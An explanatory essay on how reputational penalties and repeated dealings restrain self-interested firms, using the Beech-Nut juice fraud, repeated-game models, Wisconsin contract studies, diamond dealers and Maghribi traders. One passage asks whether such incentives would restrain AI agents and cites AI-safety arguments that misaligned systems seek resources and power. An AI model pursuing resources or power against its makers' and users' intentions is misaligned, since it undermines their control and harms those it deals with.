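# Reputational penalties and repeated dealings as restraints on corporate misconduct, and whether they would restrain AI systems

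## What is a reputational penalty, and why might it keep a self-interested firm honest?

A reputational penalty is the value a firm loses, beyond what courts and regulators take from it, when its misconduct makes other people offer it worse terms. Customers buy less or go elsewhere, and lenders charge more interest. Since the early 1990s, economists have tried to measure these losses, mostly from the fall in a firm's share price when its wrongdoing comes out. Game theorists have studied why a trader who cares only about his own profit would deal honestly, and their usual answer is that he wants to keep trading.

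### The Beech-Nut apple juice fraud

In the 1980s the Beech-Nut Nutrition Corporation, owned by the Swiss food group Nestlé, was the second-largest maker of baby food in the United States, behind Gerber. It sold apple juice for babies as pure fruit juice. From 1977 it bought its apple concentrate from the Universal Juice Company, at up to 25 percent below the market price according to the company history *Beech-Nut Nutrition Corporation*. Federal prosecutors later charged that jars labelled "100% apple juice" contained water, beet sugar, cane and corn syrup and flavouring, with little if any apple juice, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Beech Nut Pleads Innocent*. *Babies and Profit*, an editorial in the same newspaper, estimated that such a mixture cost about a fifth as much to make as real juice.

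The managers were warned repeatedly. The fullest account is the Department of Justice's 1989 Supreme Court brief, *John F. Lavery, Petitioner v. United States of America*, which is one side's document but summarises a trial that ended in conviction. In 1978 Beech-Nut's director of research, Jerome LiCari, told John Lavery, the vice-president for operations, that the concentrate might be fake. Lavery sent two employees to inspect the supplier's blending plant, and they found a warehouse with no blending facilities. He kept the supplier but had it sign a "hold harmless" agreement to shield Beech-Nut from legal claims about the juice. Outside tests in 1979 showed that some lots were mainly corn syrup. When a plant manager suggested asking for a refund on 95,000 pounds of the concentrate, Lavery told him to put it in the mixed juices. In 1981 a Swiss laboratory wrote, unasked, that Beech-Nut's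 apple juice contained no apple juice.

Lavery dropped Universal only in June 1982, after a detective working for the apple processors' trade body told him that a lawsuit would soon expose the company. The prospect of exposure moved him where the warnings had not, but it did not make the company honest. According to the company history, a recall would have covered some 700,000 cases and might have bankrupted the firm, and Beech-Nut began quietly shipping the juice abroad while its lawyers stalled the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By the time it announced a recall, in November 1982, all but 20,000 cases had gone overseas. Fear for its reputation gives a firm a reason not to cheat, but also a reason to hide any cheating it has already done.

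In November 1986 a federal grand jury indicted Beech-Nut, its two top executives and others on 470 counts. A year later the company pleaded guilty to 215 of them and paid a record fine of $2 million. It also agreed to pay the cost of the federal investigation and what the editorial calls a substantial settlement with consumers. New York State collected another $250,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beech-Nut Nutrition Corp. paid a $250,000 state* (1988). Lavery and the company's president, Niels Hoyvald, were each sentenced to a year and a day and fined $100,000. An appeals court reversed Lavery's food-law convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong place, but it upheld his convictions for mail fraud and conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let those stand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phony Juice Conviction Stands*.

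Beech-Nut's apple juice sales fell by about 20 percent within a few months of the indictment, and its share of the baby-food market fell from more than 20 percent in early 1986 to 16 percent in 1987. Analysts had put the company's 1986 sales at about $125 million. If the market stayed the same size, losing a fifth of its share would mean about $25 million less in sales a year, compared with fines of $2.25 million. The comparison is rough because sales are not profits and it leaves out the consumer settlement. Nestlé did not publish its subsidiary's figures, so the reports of near-record losses in 1987 rest on what company sources told *Business Week*. By 1989 Beech-Nut had won back some of the lost share, but the promotional campaign was so expensive that it almost wiped out the profit margin. Later that year Nestlé sold the company to Ralston Purina for an estimated $85 million.

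The timing makes it hard to credit customers with policing the firm. Apple juice sales kept growing through the fraud, the recall, and four years of federal investigation. They dropped only when prosecutors made the matter public, long after the last jar of fake juice had left the shops. Parents could hardly have reacted earlier, since even LiCari, who had a laboratory, had no definitive test for the purity of apple juice. The Los Angeles Times argued in its editorial that the case should be a lesson to people who thought the market protected consumers well enough without the FDA.

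That moral holds for detection, but the indictment did much of its damage through the customers who read about it, and legal action often works this way. The historian Edward Balleisen gives an older example in *Corporate Reputation Roundtable* (2013), written with Clarke and colleagues. In December 1894 the US Post Office issued a fraud order against the mail-order merchant Richard Sears over lottery-like promotions. Under such an order, clerks stamped "FRAUDULENT" in red on letters addressed to the firm and returned them to the customers. Balleisen thinks the order was arguably a far greater commercial danger than a civil suit or a criminal prosecution. Sears rushed to Washington, promised to reform his marketing, and escaped.

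### Reputation as a sum of money

The financial economist Jonathan Karpoff, whose definitions much of this research follows, describes a firm's reputation as the present value of the better terms it gets because the parties it deals with trust it not to cheat. Present value is what a stream of future sums is worth today. If a trusted baby-food maker sells more jars than an identical firm that nobody trusts, and borrows more cheaply, its reputation is worth whatever those extra cash flows are worth today. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, because a company that many people dislike can still have an excellent reputation in Karpoff's sense as long as those who deal with it expect to get what they pay for.

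A legal penalty consists of fines, damages, settlements and ordered clean-up costs. A reputational penalty is the further value a firm loses when its misconduct makes others offer it worse terms, not counting the reversal of false gains. When Beech-Nut gave up the fake concentrate, its costs must have risen, since apples cost more than syrup. That loss was not a punishment, because it only put the firm back where an honest competitor already stood. Karpoff makes the same deduction for Xerox, which inflated its reported earnings from 1997 by booking years of expected lease payments at once. Before attributing any of the later fall in Xerox's share price to lost reputation, he subtracts the amount by which the false reports had raised the price, then the firm's fines and lawsuit settlement.

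A reputational penalty depends as much on who is harmed as on how large the harm is. A counterparty is anyone who trades with the firm, such as a customer, supplier, employee, lender or investor. A third party is someone harmed by a firm they have no dealings with. Parents were Beech-Nut's counterparties because they bought its products for their babies.

Karpoff illustrates harm to third parties with a subsidiary of the conglomerate Tyco International. Between 1999 and 2001, the subsidiary's employees dumped wastewater with high levels of lead and copper into the public treatment systems of two Connecticut cities, then altered samples and falsified reports to hide it. Tyco faced stiff legal penalties, but by Karpoff's account it did not lose sales or pay more for its inputs, because the people it had harmed were generally not the people it did business with.

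### Why nobody has to mean to punish

A firm can suffer a reputational penalty even if its customers have no wish to punish it. A mother who cannot check what is in a jar pays partly for the label. After reading about Beech-Nut, she may buy Gerber instead because the Beech-Nut label is now worth less to her. Similarly, a bank charges more interest to a company that has manipulated its accounts because it can no longer rely on the figures that show how risky the loan is. Karpoff likewise describes reputational losses as counterparties changing the terms on which they are willing to do business.

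Much of the appeal of reputational penalties is that customers impose them by protecting themselves. Each customer who leaves does so for her own good, so customers don't need to coordinate. A boycott, by contrast, requires people to give up something, usually a product they would rather have bought, and they are tempted to leave that sacrifice to others.

The penalty also need not match the harm in size, because counterparties respond to the risk they still face. A firm that has hurt people badly may face only a small penalty if it convinces its customers that the harm cannot happen again, or if they have nowhere else to go. Beech-Nut's customers, by contrast, could easily switch to Gerber or Heinz.

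### Dealing once and dealing again

Suppose a juice seller meets each buyer only once, the buyer cannot test the juice, and nobody she talks to will ever meet the seller. Syrup is cheaper than apples, so a seller who cares only about money fills the jar with syrup. A sensible buyer expects this and either offers the price of syrup or buys nothing. Both are worse off, because she would gladly have paid enough for real juice to give him a profit.

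Now suppose the same buyer comes back every week. Selling her one jar of syrup brings the seller the same small gain as before, but if she finds out, he loses every later sale to her. If those sales are worth more to him today than the one-off gain, he fills the jar with apple juice, even though he is as self-interested as before. The buyer now has a reason to trust him and can pay the full price, so both benefit from the prospect of further trade.

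Baby food is a harder case than that of the weekly buyer, because parents stop needing it after about two years. They are replaced by new parents who have not dealt with the company before. These parents can keep the firm honest only if news of cheating reaches them from earlier customers, through friends, newspapers or the courts. When it does, a series of short relationships can restrain the firm much as one long relationship would. Beech-Nut sold bogus juice for five years to parents who had heard no such news.

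### The claim, and the case against it

The claim to test is that an agent that cares only about its own gains may still follow ordinary commercial norms, such as labelling goods truthfully and keeping promises, because breaking them would lose it future trade. For this to work, people who can take their business elsewhere must learn of breaches, and the agent must have future trade worth protecting. Conscience and policing would help but aren't necessary.

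The same claim matters for artificial intelligence. Some writers on AI safety argue that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek resources and power, because both are useful for almost anything. They worry most about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from those their makers or users intend. Firms also seek resources, but they mostly do so by selling people things they want, under rules that both sides broadly keep. It is an open question whether AI systems would stay within norms in the same way. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as buying, selling or negotiating, over many steps. If the need for willing trading partners restrains firms, it might also restrain an AI agent that has the same need, whatever its goals. The argument would not apply to an AI system without that need.

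The economist Oliver Williamson disputed the premise about firms, arguing that economic theory had too mild a picture of self-interest. Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its critics*, describes economic agents as opportunistic, meaning "self-interest seeking with guile". *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (2006), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, contrasts the opportunist with the plainly self-interested trader of the textbooks, who drives a hard bargain but answers questions truthfully and does what he agreed to do. The opportunist lies, cheats and steals when it benefits him. Lavery's hold-harmless agreement is the sort of thing Williamson's theory would lead one to expect, because the manager, faced with evidence of fraud, protected himself against the lawsuit and went on buying.

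Williamson did not think that everyone behaves like this all the time. His view and the claim both assume an agent who would cheat for profit, but they differ on how often cheating is profitable, and so on how much contracts, inspectors and courts are needed. Karpoff thinks that for most transactions reputation gives firms a huge incentive to treat their customers, suppliers, employees and investors well. He accepts that regulation accounts for some of the trust people place in groceries and cars, and that reputation does not deter pollution. He also points out that fraud and product failure make the news, which he takes as a sign that they are relatively rare.

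I think that last argument is weaker than the rest, because newspapers can report only the frauds that somebody has uncovered. For most of the years that Beech-Nut sold sugar water as juice, a reader relying on the news would have thought the company was honest.

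## When does honesty pay in a repeated relationship?

The juice seller with a weekly customer stays honest if her later purchases are worth more to him than what he saves by using syrup in one jar. Game theorists make that comparison exact with a repeated game, in which the same parties meet again and can respond to past conduct. They most often repeat the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does.

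### The critical discount factor

Suppose two merchants in different towns swap goods by post every month. Each has to send his parcel before he can open the other's, and he can fill it with good wares or rubbish. The table gives one merchant's gain from a single exchange.

| | Partner sends good wares | Partner sends rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| He sends good wares | 3 | 0 |
| He sends rubbish | 5 | 1 |

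Sending rubbish earns a merchant more in both columns, so if the merchants deal only once, both cheat and get 1 each. Honest trade would have given them 3 each.

Suppose instead that they expect to go on trading, and that each sends good wares until the other cheats, then bad wares forever. Game theorists call this rule the grim trigger. A merchant tempted to cheat this month has to compare gains that arrive at different times. He does this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain next month is worth today, allowing for the chance that trade ends before then. A gain of 3 next month is worth 3δ today, and a gain of 3 the month after that is worth 3δ².

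Staying honest for ever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Cheating brings 5 now, but the partner sends only rubbish from next month on, so each later exchange brings 1. That is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty pays if 3/(1 − δ) is at least as large as 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This threshold is the critical discount factor. The numerator is the merchant's immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is the difference between what he earns by cheating a partner who still trusts him and what he earns from dealing with one who no longer does. If a parcel of rubbish brought in 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 0.75.

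Even a patient merchant can fall below the threshold if the relationship is likely to end soon. With interest at 1 percent a month and a 90 percent chance that the partner will still be trading next month, δ is 0.9/1.01, or about 0.89, which is well above the threshold, so honesty pays. If that chance drops to 40 percent and the interest rate stays the same, δ falls to about 0.4 and he cheats.

The injured merchant must also want to carry out the threat. He would, because once he expects rubbish, his best reply is to send rubbish too, which gets him 1 instead of 0. He doesn't need anger or a sense of justice to do this, just as Beech-Nut's customers didn't need either to switch to Gerber.

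### The premium a firm stands to lose

Most customers pay in cash, so in ordinary trade the seller is usually the one who can cheat. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a seller would maintain a level of quality that buyers cannot check before they buy. They assumed that no court would enforce the seller's promise and that managers cared only about wealth. They also assumed that if a firm cheated one customer, every customer would know by the next period and none would come back.

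The condition is easiest to derive for a firm that sells a fixed amount at constant cost. Let a good unit cost c_H to make and a bad one c_L, let the price be p, and let r be the interest rate per period. Passing off a bad unit as good saves the firm c_H − c_L, once. An honest firm earns p − c_H on each unit, and a firm that cheats loses this margin from the next period onwards. An endless income of p − c_H a period, starting next period, is worth (p − c_H)/r today. Honesty therefore pays if (p − c_H)/r is at least c_H − c_L, which rearranges to

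p ≥ c_H + r(c_H − c_L).

The Los Angeles Times put the cost of a mixture like Beech-Nut's at about a fifth of the cost of real juice. Suppose a case of real juice costs $10 to make and a case of fake juice costs $2, the interest rate is 5 percent a year, and buyers discover cheating within the year. The lowest price at which a purely self-interested firm will keep selling real juice is $10.40 a case, which is the $10 cost plus 5 percent of the $8 it would save by cheating.

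The 40 cents give the firm something to lose if it cheats. Economists usually expect competition to push the price down to cost, here $10. At that price an honest firm makes no profit on its juice, so it loses nothing when customers leave, while one year of selling fake juice brings in $8 a case. Klein and Leffler conclude that a firm selling at cost always cheats, even if its customers tell each other everything they learn about it. An informed buyer would therefore refuse an offer of real juice at $10.10, because the seller would gain more by cheating.

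Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that buyers pay for honest treatment. At a 5 percent discount rate, 40 cents a year forever is worth $8 today, the same amount the firm could gain by cheating. This $8 is also the firm's reputation, as Karpoff defines the term.

A firm that decides to cheat may also sell as much as it can before word gets out, which makes cheating more tempting than the simple formula allows. Klein and Leffler's full model includes this possibility, and they find that a high enough premium normally still deters cheating. At 5 percent interest, it fails only if the firm can raise its output by more than 20 times what it would have sold honestly.

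The buyers in Klein and Leffler's basic model know what each quality costs to make, so they can work out whether a seller will keep its promise, and they never pay for quality they do not get. Klein and Leffler accept that the model therefore contains no fraud. Beech-Nut's customers did pay for juice they did not get, so the model is a better guide to what would keep a firm honest than to how often firms cheat.

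Klein and Leffler also consider buyers who do not know a firm's costs and so cannot tell whether a high price includes a premium or only reflects an inefficient factory. They suggest that these buyers can look at what the firm has spent on things that would be worthless if it lost its customers, such as advertising or a luxurious shopfront. A firm that has spent a lot on its name is probably charging enough to make the name worth keeping.

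### What it costs to build a name

If honest juice makers earn 40 cents a case above cost, new firms should want a share. They cannot win customers by cutting the price, because buyers distrust a price below $10.40. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains that new firms must first pay to build a reputation, and that the premium also repays this cost.

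*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), an earlier working-paper version, contains the arithmetic. A new firm has no record, so buyers will pay it only what the worst product is worth. In the juice example, it must sell its first year's real juice for $2 a case, losing $8 on each. After that it can charge $10.40 and earn 40 cents a case each year, a 5 percent return on the $8. The price settles at c_H + r(c_H − c_L) because established firms would cheat if the premium were lower and new firms would keep entering if it were higher.

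The 40 cents an honest firm earns are therefore not a windfall. Shapiro warns that anyone who leaves reputation out of a firm's assets will calculate too high a rate of return and may mistake the premium for monopoly profit. The initial loss also discourages a disgraced firm from returning under a new name, since it would have to spend another $8 a case before anyone trusted it.

Shapiro's formula also bears on whether the market or the FDA should protect parents. The premium depends on c_L, the cost of the worst product that a seller can get away with. If inspectors kept everything that cost less than $6 a case to make off the market, cheating would save only $4 and the premium would fall to 20 cents. In this model, a minimum standard lets reputation work with a smaller premium. Buyers of good juice gain, while those who would have preferred the cheapest drink lose.

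### When buyers may not find out

Beech-Nut began buying the cheap concentrate in 1977, and most parents heard about it in November 1986. Shapiro's working paper models such delays by assuming that buyers learn a product's quality only after n periods. A firm that cheats then keeps its savings and its customers for n periods, so (1 + r)ⁿ − 1 replaces r in the formula. With a nine-year delay and the figures used above, a self-interested firm would need to charge about $14.40 for juice that cost it $10 to have reason to stay honest.

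Buyers may also never find out. Suppose a firm earns 3 a period if it is honest and 5 if it cheats. Each time it cheats, its buyers may discover it, and if they do, it earns 0 forever after. With a discount factor of 0.9, an honest firm's income is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, of which 3 arrives now and 27 lies in the future. Cheating in this period adds 2 and puts the 27 at risk, so honesty pays if the chance of discovery is at least 2/27, or about 7.4 percent a period.

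A firm that cheated in every period at those odds would last thirteen or fourteen periods on average before its customers caught it, yet it would do no better than an honest firm. But this result depends heavily on how much the firm values its future, as the same calculation shows for other discount factors.

| Discount factor | Value today of future honest income | Chance of discovery needed per period |
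|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 27 | 7.4% |
| 0.99 | 297 | 0.7% |

Shapiro reaches the same condition through prices. If buyers have only a one in ten chance per period of noticing poor quality, the premium has to be ten times as large, which in the juice example means $4 instead of 40 cents. A large enough premium can therefore keep a firm honest even when detection is rarer, but some customers will decide that good juice is not worth the price.

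The restraint is also weaker when customers sometimes wrongly conclude that an honest firm has cheated. Suppose that an honest firm with a discount factor of 0.9 faces a 2 percent chance of this each period, perhaps because a bad batch made someone ill. Its future is then worth about 23 instead of 27, so it has less to lose by cheating. To keep it honest, the chance of losing its customers when it cheats has to be about 10.7 percent. Suspicious customers can drive away honest sellers and give those who remain less reason to stay honest.

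### What repetition permits

Honest trade is one of many possible equilibria in a repeated game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The best-known result about repeated games is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states that when a game repeats forever and the players are patient, any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could hold them to can be an equilibrium.

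Each of the two merchants can guarantee himself at least 1 a month by always sending rubbish, so any pattern of trade that gives both more than 1 on average is possible if they are patient enough. They might both send good wares every month and get 3. Or one might always send good wares while the other sends rubbish every second month, which gives the first an average of 1.5 and the second 4. If either breaks the pattern, both send rubbish for ever. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cheated merchant still does best to keep to the pattern, since 1.5 is better than 1. Endless mutual cheating is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor.

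The theorem also covers agreements that harm outsiders, since repetition can hold people to almost any arrangement, decent or not. Suppose the two players are rival shops in the same town that have secretly agreed to charge a high price. Keeping to that price takes the place of sending good wares, and undercutting it takes the place of sending rubbish. With the same payoffs, a discount factor of 0.5 is again enough to sustain the agreement. Each shop is reliable towards the other, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. Better detection makes this worse, because shops that can watch each other's prices closely will find the agreement easier to sustain.

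Economists have complained about how little the theorem rules out. Jean Tirole called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", a remark that Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) quote in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. To find out what people do, they pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 subjects played prisoner's dilemmas for money, mostly in games that could end at random after any round. They then estimated how often people would cooperate (here, act honestly) in the first round.

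For one set of payoffs, people playing their first repeated game cooperated 49 percent of the time when the chance of another round was 10 percent, and only 62 percent when it was about 90 percent. By the fifteenth game, the rates were 20 and 81 percent. People do respond to the prospect of further dealings, but they have to learn to. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's earlier laboratory games, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience wherever it could not be an equilibrium.

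Cooperation often failed even where it could be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates of cooperation only when cooperating is still worthwhile for a player who is unsure what the other will do. The merchants' threshold of 0.5 applies when each is certain that the other will start honestly. If a merchant thinks his partner is equally likely to start honestly or to send rubbish every time, starting honestly pays only at a discount factor of 0.6 or more. Between 0.5 and 0.6, two merchants may therefore never start trading honestly, even though they would have kept it up for years.

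Cheating is also harder to deter when nobody can tell who did it. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the theorem to players who see only results, not each other's conduct. Its central condition is that one player's cheating must have a statistically different effect on the results from another's. If a bottler and its supplier can each water down the juice and the result looks the same either way, their partners cannot punish the guilty one without also punishing the innocent one.

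### Punishment by a whole community

The merchants deal with each other every month, but many sellers, such as baby-food makers, keep each customer only for a short time. News passing among customers restrains these sellers. Their discount factor depends on how long they expect to trade with the whole community, and they may expect that to be very long even if each customer buys only once.

Cheating can be unprofitable even if only some customers hear about it. The firm in the earlier example has an honest income of 3, a cheating income of 5 and a future worth 27. If a fixed share of its remaining customers hear about it each time it cheats and leave for good, cheating is unprofitable once that share reaches 7.4 percent, the same figure as before. For the firm, a small chance of losing all its customers is equivalent to a certainty of losing a few. Patchy word of mouth can therefore be enough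 to deter cheating, as long as the profit margin is wide and the trade is long-lasting.

News of cheating fades, however, and new customers arrive who have not heard it. Klein and Leffler note that both make cheating more profitable and so raise the price premium needed to prevent it. They add that a seller's size can help its customers, because if most people in a town buy from the same firm, a buyer's friends and relatives are likely to have tried it and can warn her sooner.

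In Klein and Leffler's model, customers lose nothing by shunning a cheat, because other sellers offer the same goods at the same price. Merchants in a small community can lose business by shunning him, because he may be the only person with a ship leaving this month. Each merchant is then tempted to make one profitable deal with him and leave the boycott to the others. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a remedy from earlier proofs by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley and by Ariel Rubinstein, which cover games without discounting. The others punish anyone who fails to punish the cheat, anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on.

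To punish both cheaters and those who knowingly go on dealing with them, a real community would have to know who had cheated, who had kept dealing with the cheater, and whether they knew about the cheating. Some historical trading communities shared this sort of news. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of models of cooperation, emphasises that the scope for cooperation depends on who interacts with whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments they can use.

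### The conditions for restraint

Four conditions have to hold before the prospect of future trade restrains an agent that cares only about its own gains.

1. **A future worth having.** The agent must expect to go on dealing, and at a profit. A long life is not enough, since a firm selling at cost could trade for a century and lose nothing by being shunned. An uncertain end does no great harm by itself, because the discount factor already includes it. A last date that everybody knows in advance is far more damaging, since nobody has a reason to be honest on that date, and the temptation then works back to the dates before it.

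2. **Detection.** Someone with trade to withdraw must find out about the cheating, and must be able to tell it from bad luck and from the cheating of others. The necessary chance of discovery falls as the future becomes more valuable, but it never reaches zero.

3. **A lasting identity.** Customers must be able to connect today's seller with yesterday's conduct. Klein and Leffler assume that a disgraced firm cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. They also point out that if buyers cannot tell one firm's goods from another's, a firm that cuts quality loses only part of the trade that it destroys, and the rest of the loss falls on its competitors. Where a new name costs nothing and buyers trust newcomers at once, the old name is not worth protecting.

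4. **Partners who can leave.** Suppose that the firm in the detection example kept an income of 2.5 a period after its customers caught it, because most of them had nowhere else to go. It would stay honest only if the chance of discovery were at least 44 percent, instead of 7.4. If it kept 3 or more, no chance of discovery and no discount factor would be high enough.

Klein and Leffler assume this freedom to leave. In their model, courts do not enforce promises, but a government protects property, so customers choose whom to deal with and must pay for what they receive. A firm can still cheat its customers, but if it could also take their money by force, it could ignore their opinion of its product.

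## Do repeated dealings keep traders honest in practice?

Manufacturers in Wisconsin around 1960 seldom used courts, lawyers or printed contracts against the firms they traded with, even though they had these to fall back on, unlike the customers in Klein and Leffler's model.

### Manufacturers who rarely sued

Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms to learn when businesses relied on contracts, by which he meant careful planning backed by the possibility of legal action. Most of the larger firms put their purchases on paper, but the paperwork often left the terms unsettled. Ten of the twelve purchasing agents said that the small print on their order forms frequently conflicted with the small print on the supplier's acknowledgment, and that they usually went ahead anyway. One large packaging maker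 checked its orders for five days in four different years and found no agreed terms, or no binding contract, for between 59.5 and 75 percent of them. The firm risked a loss because it printed each customer's design on the packaging and could not salvage it if the customer backed out.

When something went wrong, the two sides usually negotiated as if the contract did not exist. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellation expected to be able to drop an order if they paid the seller's main expenses, such as scrapped steel, although the law would have made them pay the seller's lost profit as well. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept such cancellations. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had been involved in a contract case that went through trial. Private contract cases made up 2,779 of the 58,293 civil cases filed in the federal district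 courts in fiscal year 1961, or less than 5 percent.

These businessmen had many other ways to punish a bad supplier. Unhappy buyers placed few repeat orders, and some industrial buyers sent each supplier's senior managers a "report card" grading its work. Purchasing agents and salesmen swapped stories about bad suppliers at trade meetings and country clubs, while credit agencies such as Dun and Bradstreet reported late payers. One purchasing agent said you don't quote contract clauses at people "if you ever want to do business again".

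Unlike Beech-Nut's customers, Wisconsin manufacturers could also check whether they had received what they ordered. They could test most industrial products, and experienced engineers wrote and read the specifications.

Firms turned to detailed contracts when a single deal was large compared with the trade that might follow it. When the Empire State Building was sold for $65 million, more than 100 lawyers acting for 34 parties drew up a 400-page contract. Makers of special industrial machines also negotiated their terms carefully, and two of their sales managers explained that each machine tied up too much of the firm's capital for them to take chances. The theory of repeated games would predict this, since the prospect of later orders does little to restrain someone who can gain a large sum today.

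The interviews do not show that the law had no effect, however. Macaulay notes that a firm's legal position can affect a negotiation even if nobody mentions it, because demanding a right is different from begging for a favour. The interviews also do not separate the wish for repeat business from other motives. The businessmen believed that people should honour their commitments, and some salesmen had known the same purchasing agents for 25 years, taking them to dinner and giving them Christmas presents. Macaulay called the study preliminary and warned that his choice of firms might have biased it considerably.

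### How diamond dealers spread the news

Diamond dealers organised their gossip, which nobody in Wisconsin did, and built a private legal system on it. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes that system in detail. At the time, the New York Diamond Dealers Club had 2,000 members, and about 80 percent of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through a member's hands.

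A diamond dealer closes a sale by shaking hands and saying "mazel u'broche", a wish of luck and blessing. The buyer often takes the stone at once and promises to pay in 30 or 60 days, roughly the time it takes to cut it, so the seller risks not being paid. A New York court might take up to three years to give judgment, and it would rarely compensate the seller for the deals he had to turn down in the meantime. A dealer with little spare cash might have to stop trading altogether.

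Club members therefore agree to take their disputes to the club's own arbitrators, and the club fines or expels anyone who goes to court instead. When Bernstein wrote, members brought about 150 disputes a year. The two sides first had to attempt a settlement, and only 30 to 40 cases went to judgment. The arbitrators kept disputes and their outcomes secret as long as the loser paid promptly. If he did not pay within ten working days, the club posted the decision in its rooms with his photograph and informed the other diamond exchanges around the world. Most dealers traded abroad, and the twenty exchanges in the world federation had agreed to enforce each other's judgments, so a defaulter could not escape by trading in another city.

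Keeping disputes secret helps with the problem of mistaken blame. A dealer who loses an honest disagreement and pays up keeps his good name, while one who defies the arbitrators loses it everywhere. Bernstein suggests that other traders may care more about whether a dealer settles or obeys the arbitrators than about whether he has ever been in a dispute. The club also acted against false rumours. In one case, a dealer wrongly accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. Although he had apologised, the arbitrators ordered him to make a full public apology and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

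Dealers refused to trade with people who might not pay them, but they had less interest in shunning people who had merely annoyed the club. In the early 1980s the club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the industry in the press. According to Bernstein, the real reason was that he published a weekly list of diamond prices, which other dealers disliked. He had not broken any contracts, and the club failed to drive him out of the trade. It later readmitted him, he joined its board of arbitrators, and his price list became an established part of the business.

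The dealers did not rely on reputation alone. A broker who received an offer of $500 a carat could tell the owner it was $400, keep the difference and be hard to catch. Buyers therefore sealed the stone in an envelope, wrote their offer on it and signed across the seal. Sellers usually put the largest stones up for public auction, partly because buyers were most tempted to default on them. New members needed two years in the industry, paid a $5,000 fee and served two years on probation, which made it hard for a disgraced dealer to come back under another name.

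Bernstein concludes that fear of a damaged reputation was the main thing keeping dealers honest, and that the arbitrators mainly strengthened that fear. Dealers told her that they offered the same terms to members and non-members, even though non-members had no obligation to accept arbitration. Lawsuits between non-members were also uncommon. However, her evidence for the equal terms is the dealers' own word, and many non-members hoped to join the club, which gave them a reason to behave like members. Some dealers had also left a new club in Los Angeles, partly, they said, because it did not offer arbitration.

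The De Beers cartel also made a good name unusually valuable in the diamond trade. It controlled 80 to 85 percent of the world's rough diamonds, sold them to between 150 and 200 chosen dealers, and rewarded those who followed its rules with more profitable stones. It also backed the world federation's efforts to make new diamond centres set up bourses and arbitration, by letting the centres know that their supply depended on it. Honest dealers may have had future profits to protect partly because a monopoly made their trade profitable.

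The system has since weakened. In *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, Richman reports that diamond merchants trust one another less and have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. If Bernstein is right that the arbitrators relied on reputation for their power, trust and arbitration would be likely to decline together.

### The Maghribi traders and the argument over courts

The best-known historical case is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant would send goods to an agent in another port to sell for him. The merchant could not see the market there, and the agent could report a lower price than he had received, neglect the goods or disappear with them.

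Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, used historical records and a simple game-theoretic model to explain why merchants hired such agents at all. He argued that the traders formed a coalition and shared news of agents' conduct, so an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing future work from the others too.

Merchants and agents in different ports wrote to each other constantly, and hundreds of their letters have survived. One agent explained that he had acted as he did so that nobody could say he had exceeded his orders. The most disputed case is that of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem whom others accused of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money. Abūn complained that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote in another letter that nobody in those lands would go into partnership with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg,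 quoted in *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012), concludes that Abūn cleared his name but still had little success in keeping or widening his circle of associates.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject Greif's account. They say that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce their agreements with agents. They accept that some traders had a web of trusted associates that helped keep agents honest. In Abūn's case, they argue that his accusers spoke in a court of law and said he had robbed the government. Greif had claimed that the traders who rebuked Abūn were as far away as Sicily, but Edwards and Ogilvie say they were 315 miles away.

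Greif replied that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, a place where people gather, not the Hebrew term for a court of law. He reads the letter as showing that Abūn feared trouble with the authorities, not that he was already in it. By his count, the secondary sources his critics cite to show that traders often sued agents contain only four such disputes in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones, and the critics mention one of these cases 13 times in 16 footnotes.

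The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Greif agrees that the Maghribis used courts for other purposes, such as registering agreements and settling debts, and that a court hearing could make cheating public. They still disagree about whether a court could have restrained a distant agent who held someone else's goods. The traders could use both Jewish and Muslim courts but considered them slow and badly informed, according to *Trading on Reputation*, a review of Greif's work in the magazine *Reason*.

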